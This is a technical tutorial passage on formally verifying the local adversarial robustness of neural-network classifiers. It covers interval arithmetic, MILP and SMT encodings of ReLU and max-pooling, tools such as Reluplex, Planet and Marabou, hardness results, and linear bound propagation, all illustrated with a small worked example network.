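# Formal verification of local adversarial robustness in neural networks with max-pooling and softmax layers

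## What a local robustness verifier must prove

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as the pixels of an image, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. The classifier is locally robust at a particular input if no small change to that input alters the predicted class. A local robustness verifier tries to prove this mathematically for all the permitted changes, whereas testing checks only some of them. Robustness is the most studied property in neural network verification, partly because it is easy to state. Albarghouthi (2021) observes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does it correctly. The requirement that the predicted class stay the same when the pixels change slightly is easy to write mathematically.

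Ordinary training does not ensure local robustness. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that an imperceptible change to a test image, found by optimisation, could change a network's prediction arbitrarily, and called the altered images adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, only one of which the network labels correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness mainly to the networks' linearity. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If every input moves by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by ε times the total of the weights' absolute values. For a neuron that takes in all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, with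 weights of average absolute value 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the sum grows by almost 4, though each pixel changes by only 0.05.

### The layers and a running example

A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, the kernel, along its input and computes the same weighted sum at every position. For a row of numbers and a kernel of width two, the output at position i is zᵢ = w₁xᵢ + w₂xᵢ₊₁ + b, where b is a constant. For images, the kernel is a small rectangle and the sum runs over the pixels under it. In both cases, each output is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. The same is true of a fully connected layer, where every output has its own weight for every input.

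A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows the affine layer and replaces negative values with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A max-pooling layer then reduces a group of values to the largest of them, p = max(a₁, …, aₙ). The network finally computes one score per class, called a logit, and a softmax layer turns the logits into positive probabilities that add up to 1: softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. A verifier can therefore prove which class the network predicts from the logits alone, but it must include the softmax layer to prove a claim about the network's confidence.

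The following network is small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the original input is (1, 0). The hidden values are a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the pooled value is p = max(a₁, a₂). The logit is p for class A and a constant 0.3 for class B. At (1, 0) both hidden values are 1, so p is 1 and the network predicts class A. Softmax would give class A a probability of about 0.67.

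### The property, and its exact solution in the example

Call the original input c and the class that the network assigns to it k. The perturbation set contains every input that the verifier must cover, usually

B(c, ε) = { x : |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }.

Mathematicians call this an ℓ∞ ball. With two inputs, it is a square. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) also covers the two common alternatives, which limit the straight-line distance (a circle) or the sum of the absolute changes (a diamond). For images, a pixel cannot be darker than black, so *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) includes only the points of the ball that are valid inputs.

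Write fᵢ(x) for the logit of class i. The margin is the logit of the original class minus the largest other logit:

m(x) = fₖ(x) − max { fᵢ(x) : i ≠ k }.

The network is locally robust at c for the radius ε if m(x) > 0 for every x in B(c, ε). An input in this set whose margin is zero or negative is a counterexample. Authors differ on whether a tie counts as a counterexample, as it does here, but the choice matters only when the smallest margin is exactly zero. Li and colleagues pose verification as a minimisation problem in which, for each rival class, one finds the smallest value of the difference between the two logits over the set and checks that it is positive.

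The definition does not require the original prediction to be correct, so a network that misclassifies a 7 as a 1 can still be robust at that image. Many benchmarks avoid this by replacing the predicted class with the true label.

In the example, when x₁ is positive, the larger of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ is x₁ + |x₂|. This is also positive, so the ReLU does not change it, and p = x₁ + |x₂|. The smallest value of p is 1 − ε, at x₁ = 1 − ε and x₂ = 0, so the smallest margin is 0.7 − ε. For ε = 0.5, the smallest margin is 0.2, at the input (0.5, 0), and the network is robust. The smallest margin reaches zero at ε = 0.7, at the input (0.3, 0), so the true robust radius is 0.7.

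The worst input lies in the middle of an edge of the square. At the two nearest corners, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), p is still 1 and the margin is 0.7, as at the centre. Someone who tested only the corners would conclude that perturbations never reduce the margin.

### Three possible answers

A verifier takes the network, the input, ε and usually a time limit. It reports a proof of robustness, returns a counterexample, or ends with neither because its method was too coarse or it ran out of time. Most tools encode the problem as constraints that describe a counterexample, so they output "unsat" (the constraints cannot all hold) when they prove robustness and "sat" when they find a counterexample.

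A verifier is sound if it never declares a network robust when a counterexample exists. A sound verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that soundness excludes missed violations and completeness excludes false alarms. They add that designers who cannot get both in reasonable time now commonly give up completeness.

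Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every case, and the time that complete verifiers need can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would certify. Verifiers therefore run with time limits, which De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, note comprom
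ises their completeness in practice. However, a complete verifier settles more cases when the user extends the limit, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, whereas a method that is too coarse to settle a question will not settle it with more time.

The scoring of the field's annual competition treats a wrong answer as much worse than no answer. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 for an incorrect result, so one mistake cancelled fifteen successes. The organisers generally did not know the right answers beforehand. When two tools disagreed, they put the burden of proof on the one that reported a counterexample. This rule is sensible because anyone can check a counterexample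 by running the network on it, while there is no such quick test for a bare claim of robustness.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack searches for a counterexample but is not guaranteed to find one. Most attacks use the gradient to compute the direction in which the margin falls fastest, take a step in that direction, and repeat while staying inside the perturbation set. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). A successful attack disproves robustness as conclusively as a verifier could, but a failed attack leaves open whether a counterexample exists.

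An attack can easily miss a counterexample, as in the running example with ε = 0.8. The input (0.2, 0) is now a counterexample, since p is 0.2 there and class B wins. Suppose an attack starts at (1, 0) and takes one step, moving each coordinate by the full 0.8 in the direction that should reduce the margin according to the gradient. At the start a₁ and a₂ tie, and max-pooling code usually passes the gradient back through only one of them, say a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Both coordinates then decrease, and the attack lands on (0.2, −0.8). There a₁ is 0 but a₂ is 1, so p is 1 and the margin is still 0.7.

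Smaller steps would find the counterexample here, but even a thorough attack can miss one. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *SoundnessBench*. For each chosen test input, they picked a point near the edge of the perturbation set and trained the network to misclassify that point while resisting attacks everywhere else. They then attacked the networks with 1,000 restarts of PGD at 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, which combines several strategies. Across 26 small networks, 206 of the planted counterexamples survived both attacks. The inputs had at most 75 coordinates, so the size of the search space does not explain the misses. The errors lie in very thin regions. In the two networks where the team measured it, the planted points were on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified input, while ε was 0.5 and 0.2.

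These pockets are artificial and do not show how often ordinary networks contain something similar, but there is older evidence on that. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine published defences had looked robust because their gradients misled the attacks. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one in part. Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did on image classifiers trained by several methods. For one MNIST classifier and ε = 0.1, the verifier found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images. It also proved the classifier robust on all the others, which no attack could have done.

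### From one verdict to a radius

A verifier tests robustness at one value of ε. To measure robustness, one asks how large ε can become before a counterexample appears. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines the local robustness radius ε* as the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of all ε for which the perturbation set contains a counterexample. Each perturbation set contains all the smaller ones, so a proof at one ε also holds at every smaller ε, and a counterexample at one ε is also a counterexample at every larger ε.

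That makes binary search possible. In the example, suppose a complete verifier starts with the range from 0 to 1. It proves robustness at 0.5 and finds a counterexample at 0.75, such as (0.25, 0). It then proves robustness at 0.625 and 0.6875 and finds a counterexample at 0.71875. After five queries, the search has narrowed the range to between 0.6875 and 0.71875, which contains the true radius of 0.7.

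The certified radius is the largest ε for which a method has proved robustness, here 0.6875. If the method is sound, this radius never exceeds the true robust radius, but it can be far below it, so a small certified radius may mean that the network is fragile or only that the method is weak. One way to tell is to bound the true radius from both sides, as *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) does by searching with a verifier for a lower bound and with PGD attacks for an upper bound. The true radius lies between the two. If they are far apart, the verifier, the attack or both are too weak.

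On real networks the search often fails to finish. Elsaleh and colleagues tried to determine the radius for 1,000 MNIST images to a precision of 0.001, on a fully connected network from an earlier edition of the competition. Their baseline succeeded for 160 images within the time limit, and reusing facts from earlier queries raised this to 185. Timeouts tend to concentrate near the radius, where verdicts change from proof to counterexample. Many of the timeouts in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) fell in this region, even with an hour for each query. This is to be expected, since the smallest margin is close to zero there and only a nearly exact calculation can determine its sign.

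### Interval arithmetic

The simplest sound method replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. Albarghouthi gives the rules for computing these ranges. The lower end of a weighted sum uses the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight, and the upper end does the reverse. ReLU and the maximum never decrease when an input grows, so each can be applied to the lower and upper ends separately. The whole calculation takes little more computation than running the network twice.

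For ε = 0.5 in the example, x₁ lies in [0.5, 1.5] and x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5], so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie in [0, 2]. ReLU leaves these values unchanged, and their maximum also lies in [0, 2]. This shows only that p ≥ 0, so the method can guarantee only that the margin is at least −0.3. The negative bound is not a counterexample, because no input in the set produces p = 0, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

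For other values of ε, the lower end of p is max(0, 1 − 2ε). The bound on the margin is 0.7 − 2ε for ε up to 0.5, and it is positive only for ε below 0.35.

| ε | Smallest margin | Interval bound on the margin | Answer from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | proved |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | unknown |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | unknown |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.3 | unknown |

The last two rows have the same bound, −0.3, although the network is robust in only one of them, so the bound alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

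Albarghouthi explains that the loss occurs because intervals don't record how values depend on each other. The standard illustration is x + (−x), which is always zero. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1] because it treats the two terms as if they could vary separately. Tjeng and colleagues note that interval bounds are the best possible for the first layer, whose inputs do vary independently. In the running example, a₁ and a₂ can each reach 0 when ε is 0.5. But a₁ is 0 only at (0.5, −0.5), where a₂ is 1, and a₂ is 0 only at (0.5, 0.5), where a₁ is 1. The error enters at the max-pooling step, where interval arithmetic combines two minima that no single input attains together. As a result, it proves robustness only for ε below 0.35, although the network is robust for every ε below 0.7.

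## Exact encodings of convolution and ReLU for SMT and MILP solvers

An exact encoding keeps the dependence between values that interval arithmetic discards. It gives every value in the network its own variable, writes every layer as constraints on those variables, and then adds the opposite of what the user hopes to prove:

find x such that |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i, and fⱼ(x) ≥ fₖ(x) for some class j ≠ k.

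Any solution to the constraints is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the network is robust. A counterexample needs only one rival class to beat the correct one, so a verifier for ten digits can run nine separate queries, one per rival, or a single query in which the solver chooses the rival. Tjeng and colleagues first remove every class whose logit they can prove is never the largest.

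Two kinds of solver accept such queries. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints can be satisfied. A MILP (mixed-integer linear programming) solver optimises a linear function subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Both rely on linear programming, which handles linear constraints on real numbers efficiently, so the difficulty comes from the nonlinear layers.

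### Convolution and batch normalisation

Convolution needs no special encoding because its outputs are affine functions of the input. Its weight matrix has many zeros and repeated entries. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, treats a convolutional layer as a set of ordinary linear nodes that share weights. The layer in his digit classifier has 507 outputs with 16 inputs each, which gives 8,112 weight-input products, compared with 397,488 for a fully connected layer of the same size.

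Batch normalisation rescales each value z to γ(z − μ)/σ + β. During training μ and σ come from the current batch of data, but afterwards all four numbers are constants. Substituting z = w·x + b gives

(γ/σ) w·x + γ(b − μ)/σ + β,

which is another affine function. The verifier can therefore multiply the preceding layer's weights by γ/σ, change its constant and delete the normalisation layer. Tjeng and colleagues point out that shortcut connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one, are linear as well.

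### Each ReLU as a choice between two cases

A ReLU with input z and output a is either active (z ≥ 0 and a = z) or inactive (z ≤ 0 and a = 0). Both cases, called phases, are linear, so once every ReLU's phase is fixed, a single linear program decides the query. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of phases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

A MILP encoding expresses the choice with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If the verifier knows that z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, four constraints suffice:

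a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

When δ = 1, the last constraint becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z gives a = z, and a ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. When δ = 0, the third constraint becomes a ≤ 0, so a = 0 because a ≥ 0 also holds, and a ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The remaining constraint in each case holds because z lies in [l, u].

A MILP solver first lets each δ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the query into a linear program. If the linear program has no solution, neither does the original query. If its solution gives some δ a fractional value, the solver picks one such δ, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and repeats the procedure in each.

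In the running example with ε = 0.6, x₁ lies in [0.4, 1.6] and x₂ in [−0.6, 0.6]. The ReLU inputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range over [−0.2, 2.2], so both neurons are unstable, meaning that their inputs can be positive or negative within the perturbation set. The encoding is:

a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂, a₁ ≤ 2.2δ₁, a₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 0.2(1 − δ₁)
a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂, a₂ ≤ 2.2δ₂, a₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 0.2(1 − δ₂)

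A counterexample needs p = max(a₁, a₂) ≤ 0.3. The larger of two numbers is at most 0.3 exactly when both are, so here the solver can simply add a₁ ≤ 0.3 and a₂ ≤ 0.3. (Max-pooling in the middle of a network needs an encoding of its own.)

These constraints contradict each other. Adding a₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ to a₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂ gives a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2x₁ ≥ 0.8, but the counterexample requires a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.6. The network is therefore robust at ε = 0.6, where interval arithmetic guarantees only a margin of −0.3. The contradiction does not depend on δ₁ or δ₂, so the solver finishes after its first linear program, without splitting into cases.

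### Why tight bounds decide the running time

The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, but the solver starts from a looser linear program in which δ can take any value between 0 and 1. The four constraints then allow a to be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l). At z = 0, where the true output is 0, the range [−0.2, 2.2] allows a to reach 0.18, while the wider range [−2.2, 2.2] allows it to reach 1.1. Several early MILP verifiers used symmetric ranges like the second one. The solver has to split cases to eliminate the false solutions that the relaxation allows.

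Tight bounds can also remove the need for δ. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active and a = z, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and a = 0. In the running example, the ReLU is always active at ε = 0.5, where l = 0.

Better bounds take longer to compute, so Tjeng and colleagues tighten them progressively. They start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs for the minimum and maximum of z only when the intervals do not determine its sign. They measured the effect in 2017 on an MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units, at ε = 0.1. Their verifier took an average of 3.44 seconds per image to compute the bounds and 0.08 seconds to solve the main problem, exploring about two search nodes. When they computed l and u over all possible images instead of the perturbation set, the main problem took 56.47 seconds and about 650 nodes. Using linear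 programs from the start more than doubled the time needed to compute the bounds without reducing the search.

The same verifier could handle convolutional and residual networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, despite the astronomical number of theoretical cases, because a large fraction of the ReLUs were stable. However, the network in the timing test was trained with a method designed for robustness, so its times are weak evidence about networks trained in the ordinary way.

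### The SMT route

An SMT solver combines a SAT solver, which handles true-or-false choices, with a procedure for a particular kind of arithmetic. For a ReLU network, the choices are whether each ReLU is active or inactive. General-purpose solvers do poorly on such queries. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested several on eight simple queries about networks with 300 ReLUs, allowing four hours per query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and the optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The researchers attributed the SMT solvers' poor results to slow exact arithmetic and a lack of direct support for ReLUs.

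Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex stores a current value for every variable, along with equations that express some variables (called basic) in terms of the others. If a non-basic variable is outside its bounds, simplex moves it inside and recalculates the basic ones. If a basic variable is outside its bounds, simplex first swaps it with a non-basic variable whose bounds allow the needed change. If there is no such variable, the constraints have no solution. Reluplex also treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and repairs the violations one at a time.

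At ε = 0.8, where the running example has a counterexample, Reluplex finds one in a few steps without choosing a phase for either ReLU. The variables are x₁ in [0.2, 1.8], x₂ in [−0.8, 0.8], and a₁ and a₂ in [0, 0.3], with the equations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. All values start at 0. Since x₁ is below its lower bound, simplex raises it to 0.2, which makes z₁ and z₂ 0.2 as well. The linear constraints now hold, but a₁ is 0 when it should be ReLU(0.2) = 0.2. Reluplex sets a₁ to 0.2 and then does the same for a₂. Every constraint now holds, so (x₁, x₂) = (0.2, 0) is a counterexample.

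At ε = 0.6 the repairs fail. The smallest allowed x₁ is 0.4, which would push a₁ and a₂ above their limit of 0.3. Lowering z₁ to 0.3 by moving x₂ to −0.1 raises z₂ to 0.5. Reluplex can settle this case by deriving tighter bounds as it runs. A ReLU's input never exceeds its output, so z₁ and z₂ are both at most 0.3. But z₂ = 2x₁ − z₁ is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which is above its upper bound, so there is no counterexample.

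When repairs and derived bounds are not enough, the solver splits a ReLU into its two phases and examines each. Katz and colleagues split a ReLU only after the solver had repaired it five times. They often had to split only about 10% of the ReLUs before the tighter bounds fixed the phases of all the rest.

Splitting is more efficient if the solver identifies which choices caused a contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction already follows from the first five, it can undo the last three at once instead of exploring their alternatives. Ehlers's verifier, Planet, also records the reason as a rule called a conflict clause. In the running example at ε = 0.6, making both ReLUs inactive would require x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. Together these imply x₁ ≤ 0, which no point in the perturbation set satisfies. The resulting clause is "ReLU 1 or ReLU 2 is active". Whenever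 the solver later makes ReLU 1 inactive, it uses the clause to make ReLU 2 active without solving another linear program.

Short clauses rule out more phase combinations than long ones. To shorten its clauses, Planet gives each phase constraint a slack variable that measures how much the constraint is violated, and minimises a weighted sum of the slacks. It then makes the constraint with the largest slack strict and repeats the process until the strict constraints alone have no solution. The clause includes only the phases of these strict constraints.

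### From DLV to Marabou and NeuralSAT

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) presented DLV, an early SMT-based tool that handled far larger networks than Reluplex by checking only selected points. DLV changes the values in a layer by fixed steps and tests the class at each resulting point. It then moves to the next layer, where the solver Z3 helps to find a region and step sizes that refine those of the previous layer.

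Such a search proves robustness for the whole continuous region only if the steps are minimal, meaning that no change of class can go undetected between the two ends of a step. The team acknowledged that computing minimal steps is impractical. In one of their own examples, a network with two inputs, nine points in and around the square all had the same class, although the square contained inputs of the other class. DLV found one of those inputs only when it moved on to the first hidden layer.

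DLV ran on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but it varied at most 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in the second layer. On a smaller network for colour images, it took between a few seconds and 20 minutes to find an adversarial example. Katz and colleagues objected that DLV's safety claims assume that the finite set of points represents the infinite region. Huang and colleagues defended discretisation because digital images have discrete pixel values. This is reasonable for the input layer, but values in hidden layers do not come in the same steps. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), later work showed that a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit change in the input, can guarantee minimal steps.

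Reluplex covers the continuous region, and in 2017 this restricted it to much smaller networks. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. For one of these networks, they checked local robustness at five points. These are the results for three of them:

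| ε | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | proved, 57 s | proved, 1 s | proved, 6 s |
| 0.025 | proved, 609 s | proved, 53 s | proved, 221 s |
| 0.05 | counterexample, 24 s | proved, 99 s | proved, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | counterexample, 239 s | proved, 436 s | proved, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | counterexample, 135 s | proved, 863 s | proved, 14,560 s |

A tenfold increase in ε raised the time for point 5 from six seconds to four hours. A larger perturbation set widens the range of every ReLU input, which makes more neurons unstable and loosens the starting linear program.

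Ehlers extended this kind of search to convolution and max-pooling. His MNIST network had 1,341 nodes, including the 784 input pixels. His solver, Planet, proved in under two minutes that no change of up to 8% of the intensity scale to each pixel, excluding those near the border, could make the network classify a particular 3 as a 4. For changes of up to 12%, it returned no result within four hours. The proof ruled out only one other class, so it did not fully establish local robustness.

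A second experiment by Ehlers suggests that Planet's linear constraints mattered more than its search. On 500 queries about a network that predicts vehicle collisions, Gurobi and Yices were too slow to be practical with the plain encoding. When Ehlers added Planet's linear bounds on each ReLU and max-pooling node to both solvers' encodings, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) also found Planet's relaxation tighter than Reluplex's, and noted that Planet had no rule for choosing which neurons to split first.

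Tjeng and colleagues pursued the same advantage with their MILP verifier, and reported that it found the nearest adversarial example two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. SMT-based tools have since adopted tight relaxations too. Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, but the version described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) works rather differently. At every stage of the search, it propagates linear bounds through the layers to tighten the range of each neuron. It then adds up how far all the ReLU constraints are from holding and minimises the total within the relaxation, whereas Reluplex repairs them one by one. If the total reaches zero, the current values are a solution.

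Marabou 2.0 also makes splitting faster by introducing a variable s = a − z, with s ≥ 0, for each ReLU. The active phase is then s ≤ 0 and the inactive phase is a ≤ 0, so a split changes one bound without changing the equations. In the team's measurements, this more than halved the running time of the simplex engine. Users can also send the whole problem to Gurobi as a MILP, since the two approaches tend to succeed on different queries.

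In 2024 the Marabou team were still working towards full clause learning. NeuralSAT, a verifier from 2023, is built around it. Its SAT solver assigns phases to the ReLUs, and bound propagation tests whether the assignment so far can still lead to a counterexample. If it cannot, NeuralSAT adds a conflict clause and returns to an earlier choice. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds a framework for convolutional networks on the original method, Reluplex.

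### What NP-completeness means for trained networks

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether such a query has a solution is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is in NP because, given the phase of every ReLU, one linear program can check in polynomial time whether a solution exists. They showed it is NP-hard by encoding a problem already known to be NP-hard as a network.

That problem is 3-SAT. It asks whether one can choose true or false for each of n variables so that every clause on a list holds, where a clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. Katz and colleagues use one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and compute a negation as 1 − x. A clause with the literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

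y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise. The output adds up the clauses, and the query asks whether all of them can be 1.

However, the inputs are real numbers. If every input is 0.5, the three literals in a clause add up to 1.5 and the clause counts as satisfied, whatever the formula is. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues compute max(0, η − x) + max(0, x − 1 + η) for a tiny η and require the result to lie between 0 and η. At x = 0.5 the result is 0, so the condition does not exclude it, and the proof as printed has a gap.

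The theorem is still correct. Wurm (2026) gives a construction that works for all real inputs in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. The literal x gets the value 2(x − ½) and its negation gets 2(½ − x), both clipped to [0, 1]. At most one of the two can be positive, so no input can make a variable and its negation partly true at once. The value of each clause is the sum of its three literal values, capped at 1. For a formula with m clauses, the total of the clause values, M(x), can reach m if the formula is satisfiable and never exceeds m − 1 otherwise.

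This extends to local robustness through a classifier with two logits, the constant m − ½ and M(x), where the original input is (½, …, ½) and ε = ½. At that input M is 0, so the classifier predicts the first class. The perturbation set contains an input classified as the second class exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast complete verifier would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, even if it accepted only two-class networks with two hidden layers.

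This worst-case result does not imply that any particular trained network is hard to verify. The weights in the construction are chosen to encode a logical puzzle, whereas training produces weights for a different purpose. The difficulty also depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network. If only ten of 100,000 ReLUs are unstable, checking each rival class takes at most 1,024 linear programs.

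Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that, even after small random changes to every weight, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average, unless randomised algorithms can solve all problems in NP efficiently. The hardness therefore does not, in general, depend on contrived weights that a little noise would remove. The result still concerns networks that start from the worst case, so only experiments can show how hard trained networks are to verify.

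The complexity of verification also depends on which quantities are uncertain and on the arithmetic the network uses. If every neuron outputs its weighted sum unchanged, verification takes polynomial time. Wurm proves that verifying even these linear networks is NP-hard when the weights may vary within small ranges, because the query then multiplies unknowns by each other. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer studied networks that run in the finite-precision arithmetic of real computers. They found that verifying specifications about the individual bits of the numbers is PSPACE-complete, which is widely believed to be harder than NP-complete.

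### Reusing work between related queries

Searching for a certified radius requires many queries that differ only in ε, and most verifiers solve each one without reusing earlier work. In the running example, the contradiction at ε = 0.6 came from adding two constraints. For general ε, the same sum gives a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2(1 − ε), and the right-hand side exceeds 0.6 whenever ε < 0.7. A solver that had stored this combination of constraints could prove robustness at ε = 0.65 immediately.

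*Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* applies this principle to the open-source MILP solver SYMPHONY. Each branch of a finished search comes with a combination of constraints that bounds the objective, and the bound remains valid when only the constants on the right-hand sides change. SYMPHONY can keep these bounds along with the search tree. If the coefficients change too, as they do with a new image or network, it can keep the tree but may have to recompute the bounds. The team tested this on three fully connected MNIST networks with a limit of one hour per query. These are average times for four of the combinations:

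| What changes between the queries | From scratch | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| ε, both queries robust | 538 s | 16 s |
| ε, both queries with counterexamples | 142 s | 731 s |
| The image | 1,635 s | 295 s |
| The network | 978 s | 350 s |

Reuse made 116 of the 120 queries in the second row slower. A stored tree helps rule out cases, but finding a counterexample takes only one suitable point, and SYMPHONY has no attack to find it. The average for a changed network combines 54 queries that became faster with 43 that became slower. The baseline was also weak, since nobody had compared SYMPHONY with the best MILP solvers on these problems and the experiments did not use bound propagation.

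Elsaleh and colleagues extended Marabou, which already propagates bounds, to store conflict clauses and reuse them in later queries. A SAT solver checks the stored clauses at each step of the later searches. A clause remains valid only if the new perturbation set lies inside the old one. In the running example, "ReLU 1 or ReLU 2 is active" holds at ε = 0.6 and at every smaller ε. It is false at ε = 1.2, because the input (−0.1, 0) makes both inactive, and a verifier that still relied on the clause could miss a counterexample. During a binary search, each query can therefore reuse clauses only from earlier queries with a larger ε.

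On the MNIST radius task, this reduced the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. The gain was larger when the verifier split difficult input regions into smaller ones, since each smaller region lies inside the original. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking system, the average fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. These savings are far smaller than SYMPHONY's best, but they better indicate what users of current verifiers can expect.

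## Linear bounds and branch and bound

The time needed to solve an exact encoding depends largely on how tight its starting relaxation is, and the strongest current verifiers focus mostly on tightening this relaxation. They bound the margin from below with linear functions, which takes little more than matrix multiplication, and split the problem into cases only where the bound is too weak.

The running example is too easy to show how this works, because one linear program proves robustness for every ε below 0.7 without a split. A network with one input and three ReLUs is more instructive. Its input x ranges over [−1, 1], and its margin is

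f(x) = 0.6 + ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 0.5).

For x ≥ 0, the margin is 0.6 + x − (x + 0.5) = 0.1. For x between −0.5 and 0, it is 0.1 − 2x, and below −0.5 it is 0.6 − x, which is at least 1.1. The minimum margin is therefore 0.1, so the network is robust. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of only 0.6 + 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.9.

### The triangle relaxation

Take an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, where l < 0 < u. Its graph is a line with a bend at zero. The triangle relaxation, which Ehlers used in Planet, replaces the graph with the smallest convex region that contains it:

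a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last constraint keeps the output on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above that line between those two points. The three constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). A MILP solver starts from the same triangle when it lets δ take fractional values.

In the example, the third ReLU has inputs in [−0.5, 1.5], so its upper line is 0.75(x + 1). The outputs of the other two are at least max(0, x) and max(0, −x), which add up to |x|. The linear program therefore minimises

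0.6 + |x| − 0.75(x + 1) = −0.15 + |x| − 0.75x,

and its minimum is −0.15, at x = 0. There the relaxation allows the third ReLU to output 0.75, although its true output is 0.5. This excess of 0.25 is the whole difference between −0.15 and the true minimum of 0.1.

### Back-substitution through the layers

Solving a linear program for every bound is slow on a large network. Bound propagation simplifies the triangle further by keeping its upper line and replacing its two lower lines with one, a ≥ αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. This line never rises above the ReLU, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

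CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, carries such lines backwards from the output to the input. DeepPoly, another widely used method, works in much the same way. The verifier starts with the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To bound the margin from below, it replaces each output with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. The resulting bound is linear in the layer's inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The verifier inserts those sums, collects the terms and repeats the procedure until only the network's inputs remain.

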